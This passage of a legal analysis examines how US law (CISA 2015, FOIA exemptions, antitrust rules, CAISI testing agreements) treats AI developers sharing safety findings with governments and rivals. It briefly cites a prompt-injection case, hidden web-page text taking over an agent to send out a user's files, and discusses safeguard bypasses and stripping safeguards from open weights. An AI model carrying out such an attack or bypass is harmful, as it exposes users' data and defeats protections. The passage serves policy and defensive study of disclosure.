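- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker past a security control;
- the actual or potential harm caused by an incident.

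Under the definitions behind these terms, most hard cases depend on whether an AI safeguard is a "security control". A security control is a management, operational or technical control that protects against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control.

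The other protected kind of information is the defensive measure, an action, device, technique or other measure applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or vulnerability. A software patch is one example. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm another party's system without consent, so the Act does not protect a company that hacks its attackers back.

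A company must also share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. A "cybersecurity threat" does not include an action that solely violates a consumer product's terms of service, which may make it harder to claim protection for information about AI safeguards.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that none of these definitions mentions AI, and that some observers want Congress to expand them so companies know what they can safely share. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says the Act covers AI-related information to the extent that it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. The law firm FMG Law gives the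 same condition. Neither source specifies which AI findings meet it. For details, the agency refers companies to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024).

### Permission to share

Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, the Act first allows a company to share an indicator or a defensive measure with another company or with the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The company may do so even where a privacy statute would normally forbid the disclosure, but it must still follow the rules on classified information.

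The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves existing and future contracts in force. If a developer scans a customer's software under a confidentiality agreement and its model finds a flaw, the developer still has to honor the agreement. The recipient of an indicator must also respect any lawful restriction the sender placed on its use, so a developer can share a flaw with another company on condition that the company doesn't pass it on.

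The permission in CISA 2015 doesn't extend to sharing with foreign powers, a term that in American surveillance law includes foreign governments. The Act doesn't forbid a developer from reporting a flaw to UK AISI, but the developer would have to rely on British law and its agreement with the institute for protection.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must either review it and remove any information not directly related to a cybersecurity threat that the company knows to be personal information about a specific individual, or use software set up to remove such information. This requirement could affect AI findings that include conversations. If a developer found a bypass in a user's chat log, it would have to remove the user's name and medical history but could keep the prompt that defeated the safeguard. If the user seemed to be an attacker, identifying details might be directly related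 to the threat and could stay in.

### Secrecy and use inside the government

An indicator that a company shares with the federal government under the Act is exempt from FOIA, and under the U.S. Code agencies must withhold it from the public "without discretion". This protection is much stronger than Exemption 4, which by itself only permits an agency to withhold information. The foreseeable-harm rule does not apply, because the Act itself prohibits disclosure. The Act also overrides state and local public-records laws. The government has since relied on the Act in the lawsuit over the White House framework.

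A company can also designate an indicator as its own commercial, financial and proprietary information, and the government must then treat it that way. In principle, a developer can therefore designate a flaw in someone else's web server as its own business information, a claim that would be hard to argue under Exemption 4.

However, the exemption covers only the indicator, so one page describing a vulnerability does not make a long evaluation report secret throughout. It also covers only what someone "shared with the Federal Government". If CAISI's own testers discover a flaw, it is hard to say who shared it, and the agency may have to return to the arguments in the hearing aid and raisin cases. A developer could improve its position by finding the flaw first and reporting it.

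Sharing an indicator does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection that already applies to it, whereas a company usually gives up privilege when it voluntarily shows material to an agency. The benefit is probably modest. A lawyer's memo on whether to release a model is rarely necessary to describe a vulnerability, so most of it would not be an indicator. Privilege also never protected the fact that the developer knew about the flaw on a certain date.

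The Act lets officials use an indicator only for certain purposes. They may use it for a cybersecurity purpose or to identify a threat or vulnerability. They may also use it to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect children from serious threats, and to investigate or prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud and trade secret theft. Stockpiling a flaw for offensive hacking is not a listed purpose, but the Act also disclaims any effect on authorized intelligence activities, so it will not fully reassure a developer worried about stockpiling.

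Federal, state and local governments also may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions. They may, however, use indicators to inform regulations specifically aimed at preventing or mitigating cybersecurity threats to information systems. For example, an agency could draw on many reports of one kind of flaw when writing a security rule, but it could not use any of those reports to penalize a company for otherwise lawful conduct.

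The export-control episode of June 2026 shows why a developer would value this limit and how uncertain it is. Suppose the research on Fable 5's safeguards had reached the government as a cyber threat indicator. Anthropic could have argued that offering the model was a lawful activity and that the Commerce Department could not use the research to restrict it. Anthropic could have argued this even though the research reportedly came from Amazon, because the Act protects any company's lawful activities, not only those of the company that shared the indicator. The government could have replied that the bypass did not qualify as an indicator. It could also have relied on its own tests, since the limit applies to information that others provide under the Act.

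Shared indicators are protected from the public and from regulators, but they circulate widely inside the government. Indicators that enter through Homeland Security's automated system go to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Indicators that arrive in other ways must reach the same bodies as quickly as practicable. CISA may also share what it receives, in anonymized form, with industry, state governments and foreign partners, subject to markings that limit distribution. A developer that reports an unpatched flaw gets a firm FOIA exemption, but many more people may learn of the flaw than if the developer had told one testing team.

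### What the liability protection covers

Under the U.S. Code, no one can maintain a lawsuit against a private company for monitoring an information system, or for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, if the company followed the Act. Courts must promptly dismiss such suits.

Summaries of the Act sometimes overstate its liability protection. The Congressional Research Service includes "implementing protective actions" among the activities shielded from liability. The Act authorizes companies to operate defensive measures on their own systems, or on others' with written consent, but its liability section mentions only monitoring systems and sharing or receiving information. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), describes the protection more narrowly, in line with the Act's text.

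Monitoring is somewhat relevant to AI companies because they scan what their users type. A developer sued for violating privacy by searching prompts for signs of hacking could ask the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was monitoring its own system for a cybersecurity purpose. The argument would be much weaker if the developer were scanning for attempts to make a pathogen. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most use happens on other people's machines, where the developer has nothing to monitor.

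The liability section does not cover harm done by a released model. If the attackers in the hospital example had used the developer's model to find their way in, the hospital could sue, claiming that the developer was negligent to release a model it knew could help attackers break in. The suit would go ahead even if the developer had reported the model's abilities to Homeland Security in compliance with the Act, because the hospital would be suing over the release rather than the report.

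Suppose instead that the maker of the flawed web server sued the developer for telling the government about the flaw, claiming that the disclosure damaged its business. The protection covers suits over sharing an indicator, so the court would have to dismiss this one if the developer had used a qualifying channel.

The hospital might also sue because the developer knew about the flaw for weeks and warned nobody, a claim that falls between these cases. CISA 2015 creates no duty to share an indicator or to warn anyone after receiving one, and no liability for staying out of the voluntary program. But it does not cancel duties under other laws, such as state negligence law, and it has no equivalent of the 2002 Act's bar on using a submission in civil suits. A developer reporting a serious infrastructure flaw to Homeland Security would benefit from adding the 2002 Act's marking, so that it can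 claim both statutes' protections.

### Telling CAISI or the White House

When a company shares an indicator with the federal government, its liability protection depends on the channel. The company qualifies if it uses the process that the Act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up. That process accepts indicators by email or other media, through a web form, or through an automated connection between computers.

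The automated route, called Automated Indicator Sharing, is a poor match for most AI findings. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server that automatically exchanges indicators with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is imminent, is under way or may already have succeeded. A flaw that a model has discovered but nobody has exploited does not appear to fit that definition, although it easily fits the statute's. For a non-public demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, CISA directs companies to a web form for reporting vulnerabilities. The agency has several forms and addresses, so a careful developer would check that the one it uses belongs to the statutory process.

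The channel requirement has two exceptions. A company can talk to any federal body about an indicator already shared, to describe the threat or develop a defense. A regulated company can also discuss a cybersecurity threat with its own federal regulator.

A developer that reports a new flaw directly to CAISI probably does not get the liability protection. CAISI is not part of Homeland Security, and it is hard to call it the developer's regulator because it tests models by voluntary agreement. A developer might argue that the Commerce Department as a whole became its regulator by applying export controls to AI models, but that argument would be weak for a conversation with the department's testers. The developer would be safer reporting the flaw to Homeland Security first, because later discussions with CAISI about it would then fall under the exception for indicators that a company has already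 shared.

The provision requires Homeland Security's process for indicators that arrive by email or media, web form or automated connection, but it doesn't mention spoken briefings. A developer that described a flaw to CAISI in person could therefore argue that it had done nothing inconsistent with the provision, though few lawyers would want to rely on that argument when a web form is available.

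The other protections do not seem to depend on the channel. The FOIA exemption, the preservation of privilege and the limits on regulatory use apply to indicators provided to the "Federal Government" under the Act, and a federal entity is any department, agency or component of one. The Act also allows for indicators that arrive outside the automated process, and it does not require use of the Homeland Security process. CISA's fact sheet similarly ties the liability protection to that process and describes the rest as protections for sharing with the government. An indicator that a developer gives CAISI should therefore be exempt from disclosure under FOIA, even though the developer could not invoke the liability protection if sued for sharing it.

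Legal protection is less certain for information shared with the White House. Some White House offices are agencies, but others only advise the president and are not, so it may be unclear whether a particular office counts as a federal entity. Liability protection is even harder to obtain. The president can designate a second body to run a process like Homeland Security's, after giving Congress at least 30 days' notice. However, the U.S. Code limits the candidates to the seven bodies that receive indicators automatically, which do not include the White House, and the Act rules out the Defense Department. The president could designate Commerce, which is CAISI's parent department, or the Treasury, which is responsible for the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409, without new legislation.

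The Act does not require companies to use a particular channel when they share information with each other. A developer that follows the Act's other rules gets the liability protection even if it emails a flaw directly to the maker of the web server, which has to fix it.

### Exchanges between competitors

CISA 2015 also exempts private companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. Engineers from two AI companies could therefore work together on a fix as well as share descriptions of the problem. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, another law firm's note, explains that Congress designed the antitrust and privilege protections to encourage competitors to exchange threat intelligence.

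The exemption is narrow because the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing or boycotting. It also excludes exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". Two developers could tell each other about an attack that made their coding agents leak passwords. But if they then agreed that neither would release its next model until both had fixed the problem, they would be discussing future competitive plans and would need another defense under general antitrust law.

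The exemption also applies only between private entities and only to cybersecurity. It would not cover a meeting of developers to compare the results of biological misuse tests.

### Sorting the five items

The unpatched flaw in other firms' software, item (a), is the clearest case. It is a security vulnerability in the ordinary sense, and the definition does not depend on who or what found it. The developer would share it so that someone could protect the affected systems, which is a cybersecurity purpose. The main limit is the word "necessary", which should cover a description of the flaw and a working demonstration but probably not an account of how the model was trained to find it. CISA 2015 protects this item more strongly than any other, although Exemption 4 gave it some of its weakest protection.

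It is debatable whether the safeguard bypass in (b) is covered. The argument for coverage is that a bypass is literally a method of defeating a technical control. In its reporting checklist, CISA invites companies to send the adversarial prompt used in an attack and the response that shows it worked, so the agency apparently expects to receive such material. But the checklist creates no legal rights, and a judge would have to go back to the definition of a security control.

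That definition covers threats to information systems, but many AI safeguards are meant to prevent other harms. A user who persuades a model to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium doesn't disrupt any computer or expose anyone's data. The developer could argue that making a model do what its operator forbids damages the system's integrity. An opponent would respond that the user only violated the terms of service, which Congress excluded from the definition of a cybersecurity threat. The exclusion doesn't fully settle the question, because information about defeating a security control can qualify as an indicator under language that doesn't mention a "cybersecurity threat". But it does suggest that Congress did not want every misuse of a consumer product to count.

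Whether a bypass qualifies probably depends on what the safeguard protects. If hidden text on a web page can take over an AI agent and make it send out its user's files, the bypass threatens confidentiality directly and should qualify. For this reason, the security holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent would fit the definition more easily. A bypass of a filter that stops a model from writing attack code is less clear, but the developer has a decent argument, because the filter helps protect other people's information systems and the definition does not specify whose system the control must protect. A bypass that only unlocks advice on biology is the least likely to qualify.

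Open release makes (b) harder still. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model is altering a copy on their own machine, which is hard to describe as an unauthorized effort against an information system. The argument based on protecting other people's systems still applies, so a developer of an open-weight model would do best to describe the bypass in terms of any cyberattacks it makes possible.

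The biological test result in (c) probably does not qualify. A model's ability to help someone misuse biology is not an attribute that helps defeat a security control, and the harm would come from a pathogen, not a compromised computer. Officials may use indicators to respond to a threat from a weapon of mass destruction, but that provision covers how the government may use indicators it already has and does not make a laboratory risk an indicator. CISA also places AI safety topics, including risks to human life and health, outside its playbook. The 2002 Act does not help either, because its definition mentions threats to public health only when they come from an attack on critical infrastructure or similar conduct.

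The training method and release date in (d) are business information, which neither Act was meant to protect. Parts of the training method could qualify if an engineer needed them to understand a vulnerability. For instance, CISA's checklist includes the affected model's architecture and information about its training data. The release date determines how long a defender has to fix (a), but it doesn't describe or identify the flaw, so it seems unlikely to be "necessary" for that purpose. The developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 to protect both.

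The list of proposed early recipients in (e) does not describe a threat or a vulnerability either. If two developers coordinated early access for defenders, the antitrust exemption could cover that as assistance in preventing attacks, but it expressly excludes exchanges of customer lists. Once the government had the list, the developer would have to rely on Exemption 4 to keep the names confidential. The developer could also mark the list under the 2002 Act and send it to Homeland Security as part of a plan for protecting hospitals, since that Act covers planning for repair and recovery as well as weaknesses. That argument is awkward, and it would not protect the copy that CAISI already had.

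## Antitrust risk when developers share safety information, 2000 to 2025

The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 covers only cybersecurity, so developers' other safety discussions fall under the general antitrust laws. Under those laws, how sharing the information affects competition matters more than how dangerous the information is.

A developer that talks to CAISI alone faces little antitrust risk, because the main American rule applies only to agreements between separate businesses. The risk arises when rivals take part, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to do at the White House meeting of August 4, 2026. At such a meeting, rivals could share hazard findings, mention launch dates, or agree not to release a certain kind of model before winter.

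### What Section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts hold only unreasonable restraints illegal.

A Section 1 violation requires an agreement, but a court can infer an unspoken one from the companies' behavior. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concludes that a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model is unlikely to violate Section 1. That should remain true if its rivals notice and independently do the same.

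Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, meaning they condemn the agreements without considering why the companies made them or what effect they had. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share federal antitrust enforcement. Under their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), per se illegal agreements include those to fix prices or output, rig bids, or divide up customers or territories. DOJ prosecutes the worst of these as crimes, and individuals can go to prison.

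Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. In the agencies' version of this test, officials start with the agreement's purpose and any harm it has already done. If they see a possible problem, they usually examine which market the agreement affects, how much of it the participants control, and whether the participants can still compete with each other. If harm looks likely, the companies have to show that the agreement has benefits that could outweigh the harm and was reasonably necessary to achieve them. They fail the second requirement if a practical and much less restrictive arrangement would have worked about as well.

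Courts can also use a shorter analysis for agreements that look harmful on their face. According to DOJ, a court can then presume harm and leave the companies to justify their conduct.

Federal officials, state attorneys general, competitors and customers can all bring antitrust suits. Competitors and customers file most of these suits and can normally recover three times their losses. A customer that wanted a model sooner could therefore sue a developer that had DOJ's full support.

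### When sharing information is the violation

Companies can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging information even if they never agree on what to do with it. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. They had not agreed to charge the same prices, but they understood that each would answer the others' requests. The Supreme Court treated that understanding as an agreement and found it illegal because a few companies dominated the market and the exchange tended to keep prices stable.

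The Supreme Court said in 1978 that exchanges of information between competitors are not illegal per se, so the outcome depends on what the companies share. Under the 2000 guidelines, information about prices, output, costs or strategy raised more concern than other information. Current and future plans raised more concern than historical information, as did one company's figures compared with totals that hid who had supplied them. There are few leading AI developers, and they usually most want to know each other's future plans, so talking freely would raise concern under several of these factors.

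The agencies also looked more favorably on research collaborations that took precautions, such as keeping marketing staff out of the project or having an independent third party hold sensitive information. A testing body such as CAISI could be that third party, collecting findings from each developer separately and passing on only what the others need to protect their systems.

### Four kinds of conduct, from safest to riskiest

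Telling a rival about a software flaw carries the least antitrust risk. A security hole in a web server reveals nothing about a developer's prices or products. Sharing information about it doesn't restrict anyone's output, and it helps each company keep its service running. Item (a) in the invented example is this kind of information, and CISA 2015 would usually exempt the exchange. The risk could increase if the companies also discussed which customers should get the fix first, or agreed to keep it from another competitor.

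Sharing test methods is slightly riskier but still fairly safe. Common tests make results easier to compare and can reveal dangers that one company's own staff would miss. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models. Felstead calls the restriction to public models a potential shortcoming, but it reduces antitrust risk, because testing unreleased models would have shown each developer what its rival was about to sell. An agreement not to sell any model that fails a shared test would go further than an agreement to use the test, because it would limit output. Smaller companies might also complain about a shared test that only the largest could afford.

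Release dates are much riskier to share. They are individual companies' future plans, and engineers fixing a flaw rarely need to know a rival's date. A developer that learns its main rival won't launch until spring can delay its own upgrade or keep its prices high in the meantime. A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the companies only exchanged dates, but a plaintiff could also use the exchange as evidence that they had secretly agreed on a schedule. The planned date in item (d) is therefore better shared privately with the government. Exchanging the customer list in (e) would raise a similar problem, because rivals could use such lists to divide up customers.

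Agreeing to delay or withhold a model is the riskiest of the four, because it limits output directly. The 2000 guidelines describe a closely similar hypothetical case. Two of the three makers of car carburetors agree that one will design them only for even-numbered model years and the other only for odd-numbered years. They save money on design, but their customers have two suppliers each year instead of three. The agencies would not accept the savings as an excuse, because the companies combine no work and only coordinate what each will produce. Two AI developers that took turns releasing models, or that both promised to wait six months, would have much the same problem. So would two sellers of closed models that agreed never to publish weights, because the agreement would keep free alternatives to their own products off the market.

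The developers' defense that they were protecting the public would be weaker than it sounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether the association was right about the danger, because Section 1 does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers who defended an agreement to delay models by saying that racing is unsafe would come close to making that argument.

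Developers have a better defense if the delay is a small part of a larger project. Suppose two developers test each other's unreleased models and agree that neither will launch until the tests finish. They have combined staff and expertise to do something neither could do alone, and a short wait may be reasonably necessary to make the tests useful, so a court might apply the rule of reason. But it would also ask whether the developers could have shared the results and let each company set its own launch date, as they could have in many cases.

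### Acting at the government's request

A request from an official does not make an illegal agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a specific procedure for getting permission and the companies had not followed it.

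Felstead notes that developers do not violate antitrust law when they stop work because a law or regulation requires it. American pre-release consultation mostly falls between a legal requirement and a voluntary choice, since companies are formally free to reject officials' requests but find them hard to refuse.

Antitrust risk depends on whether the companies dealt with the government separately. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and, according to the public account, did so without agreeing anything with a competitor. If officials had separately asked Anthropic to do the same and it had complied, both companies would have restricted their output without an agreement between them. That could change if an official told each company that it need only wait if the other did, and both accepted on that basis, because courts can treat companies that coordinate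 through a go-between as having agreed with each other.

Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected companies from antitrust liability when they lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. Developers can therefore jointly ask the White House for a mandatory delay on model releases. If they also agree to delay their own releases until the government answers, they can't count on that protection.

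In practice, DOJ would be reluctant to prosecute companies for doing what the White House had asked of them, though it could be less reluctant under a later administration. The request would do less to discourage lawsuits by private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

### Official guidance from 2000 to 2024

The 2000 guidelines were the agencies' first general account of how they judged cooperation between competitors. They set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not challenge a project except in extraordinary circumstances. The general zone covered projects where the participants and the joint venture together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. Three companies with 6 percent each and a joint venture with another 3 percent would have fallen outside it, because their combined share was 21 percent.

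The other zone covered research projects if at least three independent research efforts outside the project had the specialized assets and the incentive to do closely competing work. A safety project between two leading AI developers might have qualified, although their combined market share could easily have kept them out of the general zone. A project that included nearly every frontier developer would have been less likely to qualify because it would have left fewer outside rivals. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so an agreement simply to delay a release would not have qualified, even between small companies.

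In April 2014, DOJ and the FTC addressed cybersecurity separately in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. Some companies had hesitated to share technical material, such as threat signatures and alerts, with competitors. The agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They contrasted this material with current or future prices, output and business plans, according to *FTC and DOJ*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. DOJ's antitrust chief, Bill Baer, called the policy an "antitrust no-brainer", according to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Release Policy Statement on Antitrust Implications of Information Sharing*.

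The statement described how the agencies intended to enforce the law but did not change it. The law firm Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that it gave companies neither the liability protection nor the safe harbor that many had wanted from Congress. Congress gave them a statutory exemption in CISA 2015.

The DOJ and FTC withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024. In *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, they explained that courts had decided many important cases since 2000 and that the guidelines relied on other policies no longer in force. They also said the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes and did not address newer technologies, including AI. They offered no replacement and told companies to consult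 the statutes and court decisions.

The FTC reported that its commissioners voted 3 to 2 for the withdrawal. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented, criticizing the agencies for acting after the presidential election. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who voted with the majority, answered that the public expected the government to keep working during a transition, and that he looked forward to the next administration issuing new guidance. Ferguson later became the FTC's chair, which gave developers some reason to hope that guidance would return.

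The two agencies had already removed some reassurance in 2023, when they withdrew policy statements on health care that included a safety zone for exchanging information. Companies in other industries had treated that zone as if it applied to them too, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

After the withdrawals, antitrust protection was clearer for some kinds of safety information than for others. In the 2024 announcement, the agencies expressly stood by the 2014 cybersecurity statement, so a developer that shared information about a software flaw still had official reassurance as well as a statutory exemption. Neither covered the results of a biological misuse test. The law on sharing such results had not changed and was probably favorable, but a developer's lawyers would have to infer that from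 court decisions about other industries.

### Three older ways to reduce the risk

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, then extended it to production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a carefully drafted safety project could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information.

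The Act does not protect agreements that restrict output, so it would help developers test models together but not agree to withhold them. Filing the notice is also a drawback for companies that value confidentiality, because the government publishes the participants' names and the general subject of their work.

Companies can also use a procedure called a business review, in which they describe a plan to DOJ and ask whether it would object. The most relevant example is from October 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, wanted its members to exchange information about physical and computer threats. DOJ raised no objection, on the understanding that the members would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation (Braverman 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*).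 DOJ and the FTC reaffirmed this position in their 2014 statement.

The same conditions would suit AI developers exchanging information about flaws and bypasses. Developers would find them hard to meet when discussing what an unreleased model can do, because such discussions partly concern future product innovation. A favorable letter states only DOJ's current intentions and doesn't stop private lawsuits. Reviews can take months, which is too long for an unpatched flaw, so developers would need to clear a standing arrangement with DOJ before they had anything urgent to share.

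The strongest of the older protections is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a threat to national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. A company sued under antitrust law, by the government or a private party, has a defense for what it did to carry out the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

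Section 708 could in principle cover an agreement to delay the release of a dangerous model, which neither of the other two protections would. But companies can't start the process on their own, because an authorized official has to find that a threat exists and sponsor the agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, also has to find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The defense covers only conduct within the agreement's terms, and it fails if a company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. An informal White House request satisfies none of these requirements.

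### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, signed a private agreement to share safety information. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary and narrow. The Forum had spent about a year working it out with the companies' experts and lawyers.

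They may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in frontier models, such as ways past their safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A member that learns of a bypass can use that information to strengthen its own safeguards, design tests or produce training data that closes a known safety gap. It may not use it to make its product more attractive in other ways.

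The Forum has described what the agreement allows but has not published a list of banned topics. Prices, customer lists, release dates and promises to delay a model fit none of the three categories, so members would have to discuss them outside the agreement, if at all. Only Forum members could take part at first, although the Forum planned to bring in other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments.

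These limits closely follow the agencies' old advice and should make most exchanges easy to defend under the rule of reason. By February 2026 the members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of safeguard bypasses and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Competitors can learn relatively little about a company's commercial plans from any of these.

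The third category is harder to defend. A developer that warns five rivals that its unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws gives them useful safety information, but it also tells them about a product they will soon compete with. The limits on use help, since a member's safety staff can act on the warning without passing it to product planners. But those staff can't easily forget the warning, and a plaintiff would ask whether a rival changed its plans soon afterwards. A private agreement can't grant antitrust immunity, so the Forum's members would have to answer that question in court.

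## Government testing agreements, 2023 to 2026

A developer that lets a government test its model before release usually signs an agreement first. Like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, it can't change the law, so an agency that promises to keep a developer's secrets must still comply with FOIA. None of CAISI's agreements with AI developers appears to be public, so it is hard to judge how much American testers have promised.

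### From pledges to access

The earliest arrangements were public pledges. In July 2023, the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies, meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release, according to the Associated Press article *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). Sixteen companies had joined by August 2024. The federal technology news site FedScoop noted that the testing agreements from that month went further than the pledges because they let the government review the models.

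President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of powerful systems to run safety tests and share the results with the government before deployment, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that follows federal AI policy. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. After that, federal testing before release depended on agreements with individual companies.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements.

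The two institutes had signed a partnership that April. In June 2024, Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release, and the institute shared the results under that partnership, according to MeriTalk, another government technology site. A developer that consults one government should therefore ask which other governments will see the information it shares.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI renegotiated the two existing agreements, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

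Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part in the testing, but this overlooks Meta. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in late June that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models.

### What the public knows about the terms

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, and the renegotiated versions apparently are too. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST called the other three "agreements". Those are probably memoranda as well, but no public document confirms it.

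Some memoranda of understanding are binding contracts, while many only record what each side intends to do. To decide whether one is binding, a court would look at the wording and at whether the official who signed had authority to commit the government. Outsiders can't check either without the text.

According to NIST's general description, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release, as well as other research, and support testing in classified environments. Classified testing goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in Lutnick's 2025 instructions. Experts from several agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on national security.

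NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations but did not say how many took place before release. It gave the figure right after mentioning both pre-release and post-release work, so the number of pre-release tests could be much smaller.

Testing models with their safeguards reduced or removed matters more for confidentiality. The developer of a closed model never sells that version, so the public can't repeat the test even after the ordinary version comes out. That helps the developer argue that the results are still confidential. The argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards and run a similar test.

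Many terms that a developer's lawyers would care about remain unknown, including how long CAISI may keep a model or its outputs, whether the developer can review a report before other agencies receive it, what CAISI may publish, and whether a regulator may use the findings against the developer.

Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement of the 2026 agreements within a week, for unclear reasons. The same announcement is on NIST's website, and NIST also emailed it out.

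If someone filed a FOIA request for the agreements themselves, CAISI might struggle to withhold them in full. Negotiated contract terms may not count as information obtained from a person, as Exemption 4 requires. CAISI would have a stronger legal case if it redacted only the technical details a developer had supplied.

### What a promise of secrecy adds

FOIA applies to an agency's records regardless of any agreement the agency has signed. If someone requests a test report and no exemption covers it, CAISI has to release the report even if it promised the developer confidentiality. Otherwise any agency could avoid FOIA by signing confidentiality agreements.

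A promise can still help the developer in court because it supplies the assurance of privacy that Exemption 4 may require after *Argus Leader*. The promise may not have to be binding, since the assurance in that case came from regulations rather than a contract.

A useful confidentiality clause would name the material it covers, such as safeguard designs, test results and release plans, and commit CAISI to treat it as confidential. Government lawyers would probably want to add that FOIA still applies. A court could read that notice as a warning of possible disclosure, so a developer should make sure the clause also expressly promises secrecy.

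The promise can't satisfy Exemption 4's other requirements, such as that the information be commercial and come from outside the government.

In other respects a contract can go further than the exemption. A binding contract can require an agency to withhold whatever the law allows, while Exemption 4 only permits withholding. A contract can also restrict which officials see a file and require CAISI to delete the model after testing. It can require CAISI to notify the developer before any release, including of reports written by CAISI staff. This would be valuable because the usual notice procedure may cover only records that a company submitted.

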